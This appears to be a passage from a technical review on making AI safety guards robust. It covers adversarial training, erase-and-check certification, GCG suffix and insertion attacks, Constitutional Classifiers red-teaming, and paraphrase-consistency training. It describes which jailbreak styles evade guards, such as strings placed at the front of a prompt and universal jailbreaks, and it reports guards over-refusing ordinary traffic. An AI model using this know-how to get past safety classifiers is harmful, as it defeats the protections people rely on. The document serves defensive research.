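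Yi and colleagues also trained an image classifier on clean pictures and tested it on fifteen kinds of corruption. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on the corrupted pictures from 57.8% to 73.8%. The gain was especially large for noise, which resembles the perturbations used in training. Accuracy under one type of noise rose from 34.8% to 80.2%. But accuracy fell from 36.8% to 16.1% when the corruption changed the contrast. Increasing the perturbation radius improved average accuracy on corrupted pictures at first but then reduced it, because the model became less accurate on clean ones.

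For text, they perturbed BERT's embeddings, as Altinisik and colleagues did, and again the gains were small. A model trained this way on critics' short film reviews classified 91.5% of ordinary viewers' long reviews correctly, compared with 90.1% after standard training. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, models trained on telephone transcripts gained one to two points on letters and face-to-face conversations. When the task was to rate how similar two sentences are, performance improved on some transfers between datasets and got worse on others.

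The gain on film reviews may have come from adversarial training changing which features the model relies on. The distributional bound probably doesn't explain it, since a viewer's long review is not a slightly altered copy of a critic's short one.

### A guard with two features

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a guard reduces every prompt to two numbers. Feature 1 measures intent, and a prompt is harmful if this feature is positive and harmless if it is negative. Feature 2 measures surface style, such as bluntness. In the training data, harmful prompts happen to be blunter, with every harmful prompt at $(1, 0.4)$ and every harmless one at $(-1,-0.4)$. The guard computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and flags the prompt if the score is positive. There is no constant term, so the guard can't raise its recall by adding the same amount to every score.

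A prompt's distance from the decision boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$. With weights $(1,2)$, the harmful training prompts score 1.8 and lie $1.8/\sqrt5=0.805$ from the boundary. This distance is the guard's safe radius, since no smaller perturbation can flip the verdict. The safe radius is largest, at 1.077, with the maximum-margin weights $(1,0.4)$, which point in the same direction as the training prompts.

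Two new harmful queries both lack the blunt style. The first, at $(1,-0.6)$, still shows its intent clearly, while the second, at $(0.2,-0.6)$, disguises it.

| Guard | Weights | Safe radius | Score, restyled query | Score, restyled and veiled query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style-heavy | (1, 2) | 0.805 | −0.20 (missed) | −1.00 (missed) |
| Maximum-margin | (1, 0.4) | 1.077 | +0.76 (caught) | −0.04 (missed) |
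| Intent-only | (1, 0) | 1.000 | +1.00 (caught) | +0.20 (caught) |

All three guards classify the training prompts perfectly, but robust training can still distinguish between them. With $\rho=1$, the worst perturbation lowers the style-heavy guard's score on a harmful prompt from 1.8 to −0.44, while the maximum-margin guard's score stays just positive at 0.08. Training against such perturbations therefore shifts weight from style to intent, and the guard then catches the restyled query.

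That query is exactly 1.0 away from the harmful training prompts, which is inside the maximum-margin guard's safe radius but outside the style-heavy guard's. The veiled query is 1.28 away, so neither guard's radius covers it. A larger $\rho$ can't fix this because harmful and harmless training prompts are only 2.15 apart, and no boundary between them can stay more than half that distance from both.

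The intent-only guard catches the veiled query, but its safe radius is smaller than the maximum-margin guard's. Robust training does not select the intent-only guard because style also helps separate the training prompts, and using both features allows larger perturbations. In this example, robust training reduces an excessive reliance on style but does not remove it.

Yi and colleagues cite results that standard gradient training also approaches the most robust linear model under mild conditions, but much more slowly than adversarial training does. For a simple guard, part of the advantage of adversarial training could therefore disappear if the developer trained the ordinary version for long enough.

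### Distance and meaning

The argument covers rewording only if prompts with the same meaning lie close together, and in embedding space they often don't. The guard receives a list of embeddings, and $\|\delta\|$ measures the difference between two prompts position by position. Adding "Please" to the start of "Write my essay on Macbeth" shifts every word by one position, so the two prompts end up far apart. "Rate my essay on Macbeth" differs from the original in only one position, even though it is a different request.

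The perturbations can also be much smaller than the difference between two words. When Yi and colleagues measured the robustness of pre-trained encoders, they changed each coordinate of the word embeddings by at most 0.001. One of the models they compared had random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the same coordinate typically differs between two words by about 0.03, nearly thirty times as much. Replacing one word in a prompt would therefore go well beyond the changes they tested.

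A developer could instead measure distance in a later layer of the encoder, where paraphrases may lie closer together. But this works only if the encoder maps an unfamiliar phrasing near the familiar ones, and the phrasings that cause problems are the ones it maps far away.

Alternatively, the developer can replace the ball with a set of allowed rewordings. The proof above still works if "reachable by an allowed rewording" replaces "within $\rho$", and the bound then covers prompts that share no words with the original. However, the developer has to find the worst rewording of each prompt, and a limited search like DARWIN-Guard's may miss it.

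Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, makes a similar change for images. For natural distribution shifts, he trains on variations generated by a learned model instead of on small changes to the pixels. He treats perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks as separate problems.

### Queries beyond the radius

Even a sensible distance measure does not help if the new queries are too far from the training data. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not apply to such distant distributions. They give the example of cartoons and other renditions of objects that the model knows from photographs, where most pixels change. Similarly, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts small perturbations, which stay inside a Wasserstein ball by construction, with shifts in a feature that merely correlates with the label. These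 shifts can be arbitrarily large, so handling them requires other assumptions.

A few distant queries are enough to break the guarantee, because $W_\infty$ depends on the worst pair. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* also gives a looser version, in which a small share of inputs may move any distance and is assigned the highest possible loss. If 5% of the new queries have no close counterpart in training, they can add up to five percentage points to the worst-case error. Recall could fall by 50 points, however, if 10% of all queries are harmful and the distant 5% are all among them.

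New categories of harm, such as the forged sick notes in the homework example, are likely to produce such queries.

### Labels that should change

The pairing behind the theorem only matches prompts with the same label. Sinha and colleagues impose this by making the cost of changing a label infinite, and *Adversarial flows* (2024) uses a distance with the same effect. This keeps labels fixed in the mathematics, but it doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same everywhere within $\rho$.

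A harmless request in a blunt style might lie at $(-0.05,0.4)$. It is 1.05 away from the harmful training prompts, which puts it inside their safe radius, so the maximum-margin guard has to flag it, with a score of 0.11. The intent-only guard correctly lets it through.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found this failure in real image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign a different class, but kept the changes within the range where the model's prediction provably couldn't change. The classifiers therefore kept the original label, which was now wrong. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on examples of this kind. A guard certified to treat "Write my essay" and "Rate my essay" alike would have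 the same defect.

### When style is the stronger signal

The two-feature example worked because intent separated the training prompts better than style did. Suppose instead that style separates them better, with harmful prompts at $(0.4,1)$ and harmless ones at $(-0.4,-1)$. The maximum-margin weights are now $(0.4,1)$, so robust training favours a guard that relies mostly on style. This guard misses a harmful query at $(0.4,-0.6)$, which has the same intent but a different style, because it scores the query at −0.44. A guard with weights $(1,0.4)$ has a smaller safe radius (0.743 instead of 1.077) but catches the query, scoring it at +0.16.

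Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this risk in a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$. Some features are "core", meaning that they determine the outcome, while others are "spurious" and merely correlate with the core ones. The worst-case squared error on one example is

$$\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

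where $\epsilon$ is now the attacker's budget. The attack therefore acts as a penalty on large weights, and the type of norm determines how that penalty works. If the attacker's budget limits ordinary Euclidean length, the penalty is the Euclidean length of the weights. A weight of 1 on a single feature has length 1, whereas weights of 0.5 on each of two features have length 0.71. Spreading the prediction over a core feature and a spurious one thus makes the model harder to attack.

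If the budget instead limits the change to each feature separately, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight across features doesn't reduce the penalty. Under this kind of attack, the model came to rely on spurious features only when their scale was larger than that of the core features.

When Moayeri and colleagues broke the correlation in simulated test data, performance fell more for robust models that used all the features than for robust models restricted to the core ones. They then compared twenty adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks and found that the adversarially trained ones relied more on backgrounds. This is direct evidence that robust training doesn't always make a model rely more on meaning, although it comes from images, not text. Whether it applies to a guard depends on how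 strongly style predicts the label in the guard's training data.

### What a certificate covers: erase-and-check

For one kind of attack, a developer can obtain a guarantee without relying on embedding distance at all. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a procedure called erase-and-check, which wraps around an existing guard. In its simplest form, it defends against attackers who append text to a harmful request:

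1. Run the guard on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the guard again, then erase the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens.
3. Flag the prompt if the guard flags any of these versions.

If an attacker appends a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$, one of the shortened versions is exactly $P$. If the guard flags $P$ on its own, the procedure must therefore also flag $P+\alpha$, whatever $\alpha$ contains. The share of harmful requests that the procedure catches under this attack is thus at least the share that the guard catches when nothing is appended.

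Kumar and colleagues tested two guards on requests from AdvBench. Llama 2, a language model prompted to act as a guard, flagged 92% of 520 plain requests. A fine-tuned DistilBERT encoder flagged all 120 requests held out of its training. These are also the certified rates. Without erasing, an optimised suffix of 12 tokens cut the encoder's recall to zero.

With $d=20$, the procedure checks 21 versions of each prompt, so the guard has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged each version 1% of the time, independently, 19% of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. In the experiments, only about 2% of harmless prompts did so for the encoder and 3% for Llama 2. Kumar and colleagues had trained the encoder on data that included shortened copies of harmless prompts labelled as safe, which is a form of fixed augmentation.

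Checking takes much longer when the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt, because the procedure then has to try every subset of up to $d$ tokens. With the encoder, checking one prompt took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues also describe faster versions that check only some of the subsets, but these have no guarantee.

None of this protects against rewording. Erasing tokens recovers the original request when a pupil adds twenty meaningless tokens to "Write my essay on Macbeth". But if the pupil writes "I owe my teacher 800 words on Macbeth by Friday. Could you produce them?", erasing tokens can't recover the original request, so the verdict depends on how the underlying guard handles the new phrasing. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work.

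The certified rates also apply only to the kind of requests used to measure them. The encoder's 100% comes from AdvBench requests, and its training data included other requests from the same collection. If the encoder caught only 60% of the plain harmful requests in an unfamiliar dataset, its certified rate against suffixes there would also be 60%.

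## Does training against one attack protect against others?

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only added text. Perturbed training has no usable guarantee, so researchers have to measure how far its protection extends by training a model against one attack and testing it against another. The result depends on how the two attacks differ. The second may search longer for the same kind of change, put the change in a different place, or make a different kind of change. It may also come from a person who has studied the defence and is looking for its weak points.

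### A suffix moved to the front

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether training against one attack protects against others. They used classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The tasks included spotting spam, judging film reviews and picking the less harmful of two conversations. None of these is quite what a prompt-safety classifier does, though spotting spam comes close. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had classified the text correctly before the attack.

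All three of their attacks add 10 to 25 tokens to a text. RandomToken draws the tokens at random until the classifier makes a mistake. GCG, a relative of HotFlip, chooses them using the gradient, and BEAST searches for them without using the gradient. Before any adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

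In each round of training, Howe and colleagues used GCG to alter 200 texts to fool the current classifier, and added the results to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts, at most 80% of them from the pool, favouring attacks that were recent or had a high loss. They lengthened the GCG search from 8 steps to 64 during training because a search of fixed length soon found almost no successful attacks. The largest Pythia model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, so that each used a similar amount of compute. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% with further training. Accuracy on unattacked texts usually stayed the same or improved.

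| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix, up to 64 steps | GCG suffix, 128 steps | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG suffix | BEAST suffix | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random suffix | GCG suffix | Small models: success fell from above 95% to below 75%. Large models gained less |
| GCG suffix | GCG string 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their protection. Some small ones stopped improving |
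| GCG suffix | GCG string at the start | No size gave reliable protection |

Training against a strong search thus protected well against a weaker one and even against a longer run of the same search. Moving the string to the front defeated that protection, although the method of finding the string was the same. The classifiers had apparently learned to discount odd text near the end of a prompt, which is a narrower skill than discounting odd text in general. This fits the distributional argument, since extra tokens at the front take the text far outside the training radius. (Howe and colleagues ran the front-of-text test only once per model because it was expensive.)

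The result for random suffixes agrees with Adversarial Prompt Shield, where training a small encoder on random suffixes also gave it some protection against optimised ones. But small models had more trouble when the string moved. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier handled a string inserted near the end of a spam email, but failed on the harder task of comparing conversations. Encoder guards are usually even smaller, though they might behave differently because their architecture is different.

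### How attack and defence costs compare

Howe and colleagues also looked at what happens when both sides spend more. For each model size, they plotted the compute $A$ that an attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time against the compute $D$ that the developer has spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the trend lines have some slope $s$, which means that

$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

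The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size tested. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute an attacker needs. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Even when the slope is below 1, the attacker may use more compute in total, because the developer trains the model once but the attacker has to run a new search for every text. The first gains from adversarial training can also take little compute. On spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute could reduce one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. But at any given model size, the attacker can offset each further increase in training with a proportionally smaller increase in search. A low success rate at one attack strength is therefore weak evidence that a stronger attack would also rarely succeed.

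Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness, but each round took more compute. They also took more compute to attack after a given amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues in models larger than those they tested. That would not help developers who need a small guard for speed.

### Edits and insertions

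Howe and colleagues varied the search method and the position of the attack, but every attack added a string of tokens. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared more varied changes. It tested retrievers, which find passages that match a search query, rerankers, which put those passages in order, and reward models, which score answers so that a language model can learn from the scores. It did not test guards, but like a guard, each of these models reads a text and returns a number that an attacker can try to distort.

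They trained the models on five kinds of perturbation: typing errors and shuffled words, token swaps chosen by HotFlip, small changes to the embeddings, inserted text, and paraphrases. For typing errors, token swaps and inserted sentences, they added a penalty to the loss whenever the altered text $\tilde x$ scored higher than the original $x$:

$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\; s(\tilde x)-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. The embedding method added the ordinary loss on the perturbed copy, and the paraphrase method penalised any difference between the two scores.

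Tamber and colleagues trained each model at three strengths and measured whether stronger training went with more robustness. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if robustness always rises with strength and −1 if it always falls. For insertions, the original table correlates training strength with the attack's success rate, so the signs in those rows are reversed here to make a positive number always mean that robustness rises with strength.

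| Model | Attack | Typos, shuffles | Token swaps | Embeddings | Insertions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Typos, shuffles | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| | HotFlip token swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | Plausible word swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| | Inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| | Inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
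| Reranker | Typos, shuffles | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| | HotFlip token swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| | Plausible word swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| | Inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| | Inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reward model | Typos, shuffles | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| | HotFlip token swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
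| | Plausible word swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| | Inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on typing errors or token swaps helped against all three kinds of edit, including plausible word swaps, which none of the training methods used. Training on perturbed embeddings had a similar but usually weaker effect. These methods were unreliable against inserted text, and some made the reranker easier to fool. Training on insertions protected against insertions but gave the retriever and the reranker little protection against edits. The exception was the reward model, which it protected against edits better than embedding perturbations did.

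A correlation measures how consistently robustness rises, not how much. Embedding perturbations have a correlation of 0.58 with the retriever's robustness to inserted sentences, but the success rates at medium strength show only a small improvement.

| Training | Inserted sentences that raised the score: retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
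| Typos, shuffles | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
| Embeddings | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
| Insertions | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 29.6% | 21.1% | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Combining the training methods protected against inserted sentences nearly as well as training on insertions alone, and it also helped against edits. For the reward model, the combination reduced the success rate of typing errors from 93.3% to 62.7% and that of HotFlip from 95.3% to 64.7%, but plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time. These rates are high partly because the search ran for up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates each. Tamber and colleagues found that shorter searches made the models look more robust than they were.

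The exact figures would not apply to a guard, because an inserted sentence counted as a success if it raised the score at all, whereas a guard makes a mistake only when the score crosses its threshold. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer who trains a guard on typing errors and shuffled words, as Guo and colleagues did for ADRAG, should test it separately on inserted text. The weak results for paraphrase training are harder to apply, because none of the attacks involved paraphrasing.

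### Imitating human attackers

People trying to fool a classifier often change far more of a text than a word-swapping program does. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked whether a program could learn from one set of human attacks to produce training data that helps against later ones. They used datasets in which people write examples that fool a model, researchers train a new model on them, and people then attack the new model.

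One collection, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues started with BERT-Large, an encoder already trained on the first round of human attacks, and used the text generator T5 to write more attacks in the same style. In the direct imitation version, T5 receives the passage and the intended label and writes a new statement. In the steered version, a small classifier also pushes T5's choice of each word towards the intended label.

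| Additional training data | Accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Word swaps by TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Word swaps by BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitation raised accuracy on the later rounds by 7 to 11 percentage points, while word swaps lowered it on round 2 and barely changed it on round 3. But the original model had scored slightly below one third on both rounds, which is worse than guessing at random among the three possible answers. When T5 imitated ordinary examples instead of attacks, the steered version scored about 34% on every round. The human attacks therefore seem to have helped in a way that extra synthetic data alone did not.

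The evidence is much weaker for the second collection, which consists of hate speech and so is closer to a guard's task. Steered imitation of the second round of attacks raised AUC on that round from 0.76 to 0.83. On the next two rounds, AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but the standard errors were about 0.02, so these gains could be due to chance. Direct imitation slightly lowered AUC on both later rounds.

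The ANLI experiment also complicates the usual advice about choosing perturbations. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found correct labels on 78% of the steered imitations, 51% of TextFooler's word swaps and only 39% of the direct imitations. Yet training on the direct imitations helped, while training on TextFooler's swaps did not. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples also fooled the classifiers 94% to 98% of the time, more often than those of any other attack compared, so a high success rate does not show that an attack will make good training data. The researchers call these findings surprising and have no explanation for them.

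The method needs a fair number of human attacks to imitate. With 1,024 attacks, direct imitation improved accuracy on both later rounds, but with 500 it helped on only one. The extra training also made the classifier less accurate on the ordinary examples it had first learned the task from.

### Fixed tests and adapting attackers

The classifier had not seen the later rounds in these collections, but people wrote those rounds to fool other models. Nobody attacked the improved classifier itself, and Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge that people might have adapted to it.

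A fixed test set measures how often a guard misses prompts that someone chose in advance. An adapting attacker sees the verdict on one attempt and uses it to plan the next, and often needs only one success. Suppose a guard blocks 95% of the disguised requests in a fixed test. If an attacker tries 50 disguises and each independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

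$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

Real attempts are not independent. A guard that recognizes one disguise may recognize many similar ones, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than one who picks disguises at random. DARWIN-Guard's adapting attacker did much better than the attacks in the fixed test. Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this as normal.

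Testing against people who adapt their attacks is expensive. The results are also less clear-cut than those of a fixed test, because they depend on who the attackers are, how long they try and what counts as success.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually large tests of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that protect its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses it to generate harmful and harmless requests and answers, and a program then translates them, paraphrases them or applies known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Another model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. One classifier trains on the resulting prompts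 and another on the answers. Both also train on harmless text from other sources. This is mostly fixed augmentation, at a much larger scale than in the earlier examples.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. About 183 people actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions that were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. No report contained more than five answers as detailed as the unprotected model's.

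But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that strict will stop many attacks whether or not it has learned to recognize them. The result shows that determined people could not easily get past this system, but it is weak evidence about a system that people would be willing to use.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues did pay for partial successes and report them. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question in at least half the detail, while only four answered the hardest. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with long answers that earned points without being very useful.

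Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system covering chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more augmentation and a longer list of permitted topics. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts made with techniques and text changes left out of the augmentation. The protected model refused over 95% of these, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, with a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They chose the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, so the 95% may be slightly too high.

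This is good evidence that training on many disguises helps against unfamiliar ones. Another experiment supports this more directly. Increasing the number of text changes in the training data generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate, so a lower threshold cannot explain the improvement. Larger classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, much as larger models did in Howe and colleagues' experiments. However, all the target questions were about chemical weapons, so these tests don't show whether the training would help with a new category of harm.

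The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic would open a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demonstration had eight questions. According to an unofficial online summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people took part and the system withstood their attacks for five days. Four of them eventually got past all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one had found a true universal jailbreak. There was no sign in the fixed test's results that anyone could do this within a week.

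### What the 2026 version changed

Anthropic's later tests found two broad weaknesses in the original design. Some prompts look harmless until the model starts to answer them, and some answers look harmless to a classifier that has not read the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt along with the answer as the model writes it. To reduce computation, they then used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. In the production version, the first check is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations and adds almost no computation.

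Paid testers again attacked each system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The table also shows the share of ordinary traffic each system refused and each system's cost relative to the original design.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals | Relative cost |
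|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the differences in robustness are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the production version were as vulnerable as the original design, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Assuming independent discoveries, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The test conditions also differed, because the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the rewards and questions before testing the two-stage version.

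Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. They contrast this with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the difference did not come from the new architecture.

Four attacks on the original design got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard, after an average of 27 hours. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme succeeded against the last two systems. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30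 hours.

An attack that gets past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

These tests cover only the weapons questions in the constitution. They also leave out attacks that get answers to five or fewer of the eight questions, which is the kind of gap Willison had in mind. Switching to exchange classifiers required no new training on perturbed inputs. Cunningham and colleagues gave their existing prompt classifier the answer as well as the prompt, so a larger model now checked the answers. A guard that receives only the prompt can't use this solution.

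## Does a guard give the same verdict when a text is reworded?

Most users aren't trying to get past the guards, as Anthropic's testers were, but they also phrase the same thing in many ways. A guard that reacts to phrasing may block one user and let another through. Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that scoring each prompt by itself can't reveal a model that accepts one phrasing and rejects an equivalent one. Researchers have to compare verdicts on several versions of the same text to find such cases.

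*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guards on reworded texts and then trained them to be more consistent. It reworded language models' answers, not users' prompts, so its results are only indirect evidence about prompt guards. Its scores also run in the opposite direction from those in the earlier sections. A score is the probability that an answer is safe, and a guard flags an answer that scores below 0.5. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it flagged the second polite refusal as unsafe.

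### Counting flipped verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos started from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the original answers, reworded each one several times, and judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. Its judgements were not very reliable. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close equivalents. Accepting only judgements made with at least 95% confidence raised this to 83%, but the model then found only 14.5% of the true equivalents.

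Some changes in verdict may be reasonable because the rewording also changes the meaning. One guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and the supposed paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, but the second sentence still allows authorized people in.

The label-flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from a pair-level rate. If one of four paraphrases flips, the label-flip rate counts the answer fully, while the pair-level rate counts it as 25%. The stricter label-flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases, just as an attacker's chance of success rises with the number of attempts.

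Pinneri and Louizos calculated the flip rate separately for three bins, based on the original answer's score: confidently unsafe (at most 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75), and confidently safe (at least 0.75). Before training, 36% to 75% of the confidently unsafe answers had at least one paraphrase that the guard classified as safe, depending on the guard. Among confidently safe answers, the flip rate was below 1% for all six guards.

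### Training towards a shared score

The training needs no safety labels. For each set of $n$ versions of an answer, the program computes one target score $\hat p$ from the guard's own scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and then reduces the average distance from it:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-\hat p\right|$$

The simplest training target is the mean score across versions, but a few high scores can pull the mean across the threshold. Suppose a guard scores five versions of an answer at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, where higher means safer. It flags the first three, but the mean is 0.55, so training toward the mean would teach it to pass all five.

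Averaging moved the guards towards calling everything safe, and a guard that does so never flips. Pinneri and Louizos found that averaging raised safety scores, in some cases until no answers were left in the confidently unsafe bin. This may be because low-scoring answers initially often had high-scoring paraphrases, while high-scoring answers rarely had low-scoring ones. Flip rates fell, but so did accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of answers with human safety labels. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

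Their alternative, the skew-aware target, depends on which side the outliers are on:

1. Convert each score to a logit, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
2. Find the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ of the logits and compute Bowley's skewness:

$$B=\frac{Q_1+Q_3-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

3. If $B$ is clearly positive, a few versions score unusually high, so use a low target such as the 25th percentile. If it is clearly negative, use a high one such as the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, use about the 40th.

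In the example, the logits are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 2.20 and 2.94. The quartiles are −0.85, −0.41 and 2.20, which gives $B = 0.71$. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, a score of 0.30, and training pushes the two high scores down. The second row of the table shows the opposite case.

| Scores of five versions | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
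| 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the method is the least cautious of the three, although Pinneri and Louizos call it conservative. Its target follows the larger cluster of scores, so it can spread a mistake, as any consistency term can. If the answer in that row is harmful, the guard learns to miss the two versions it had correctly flagged.

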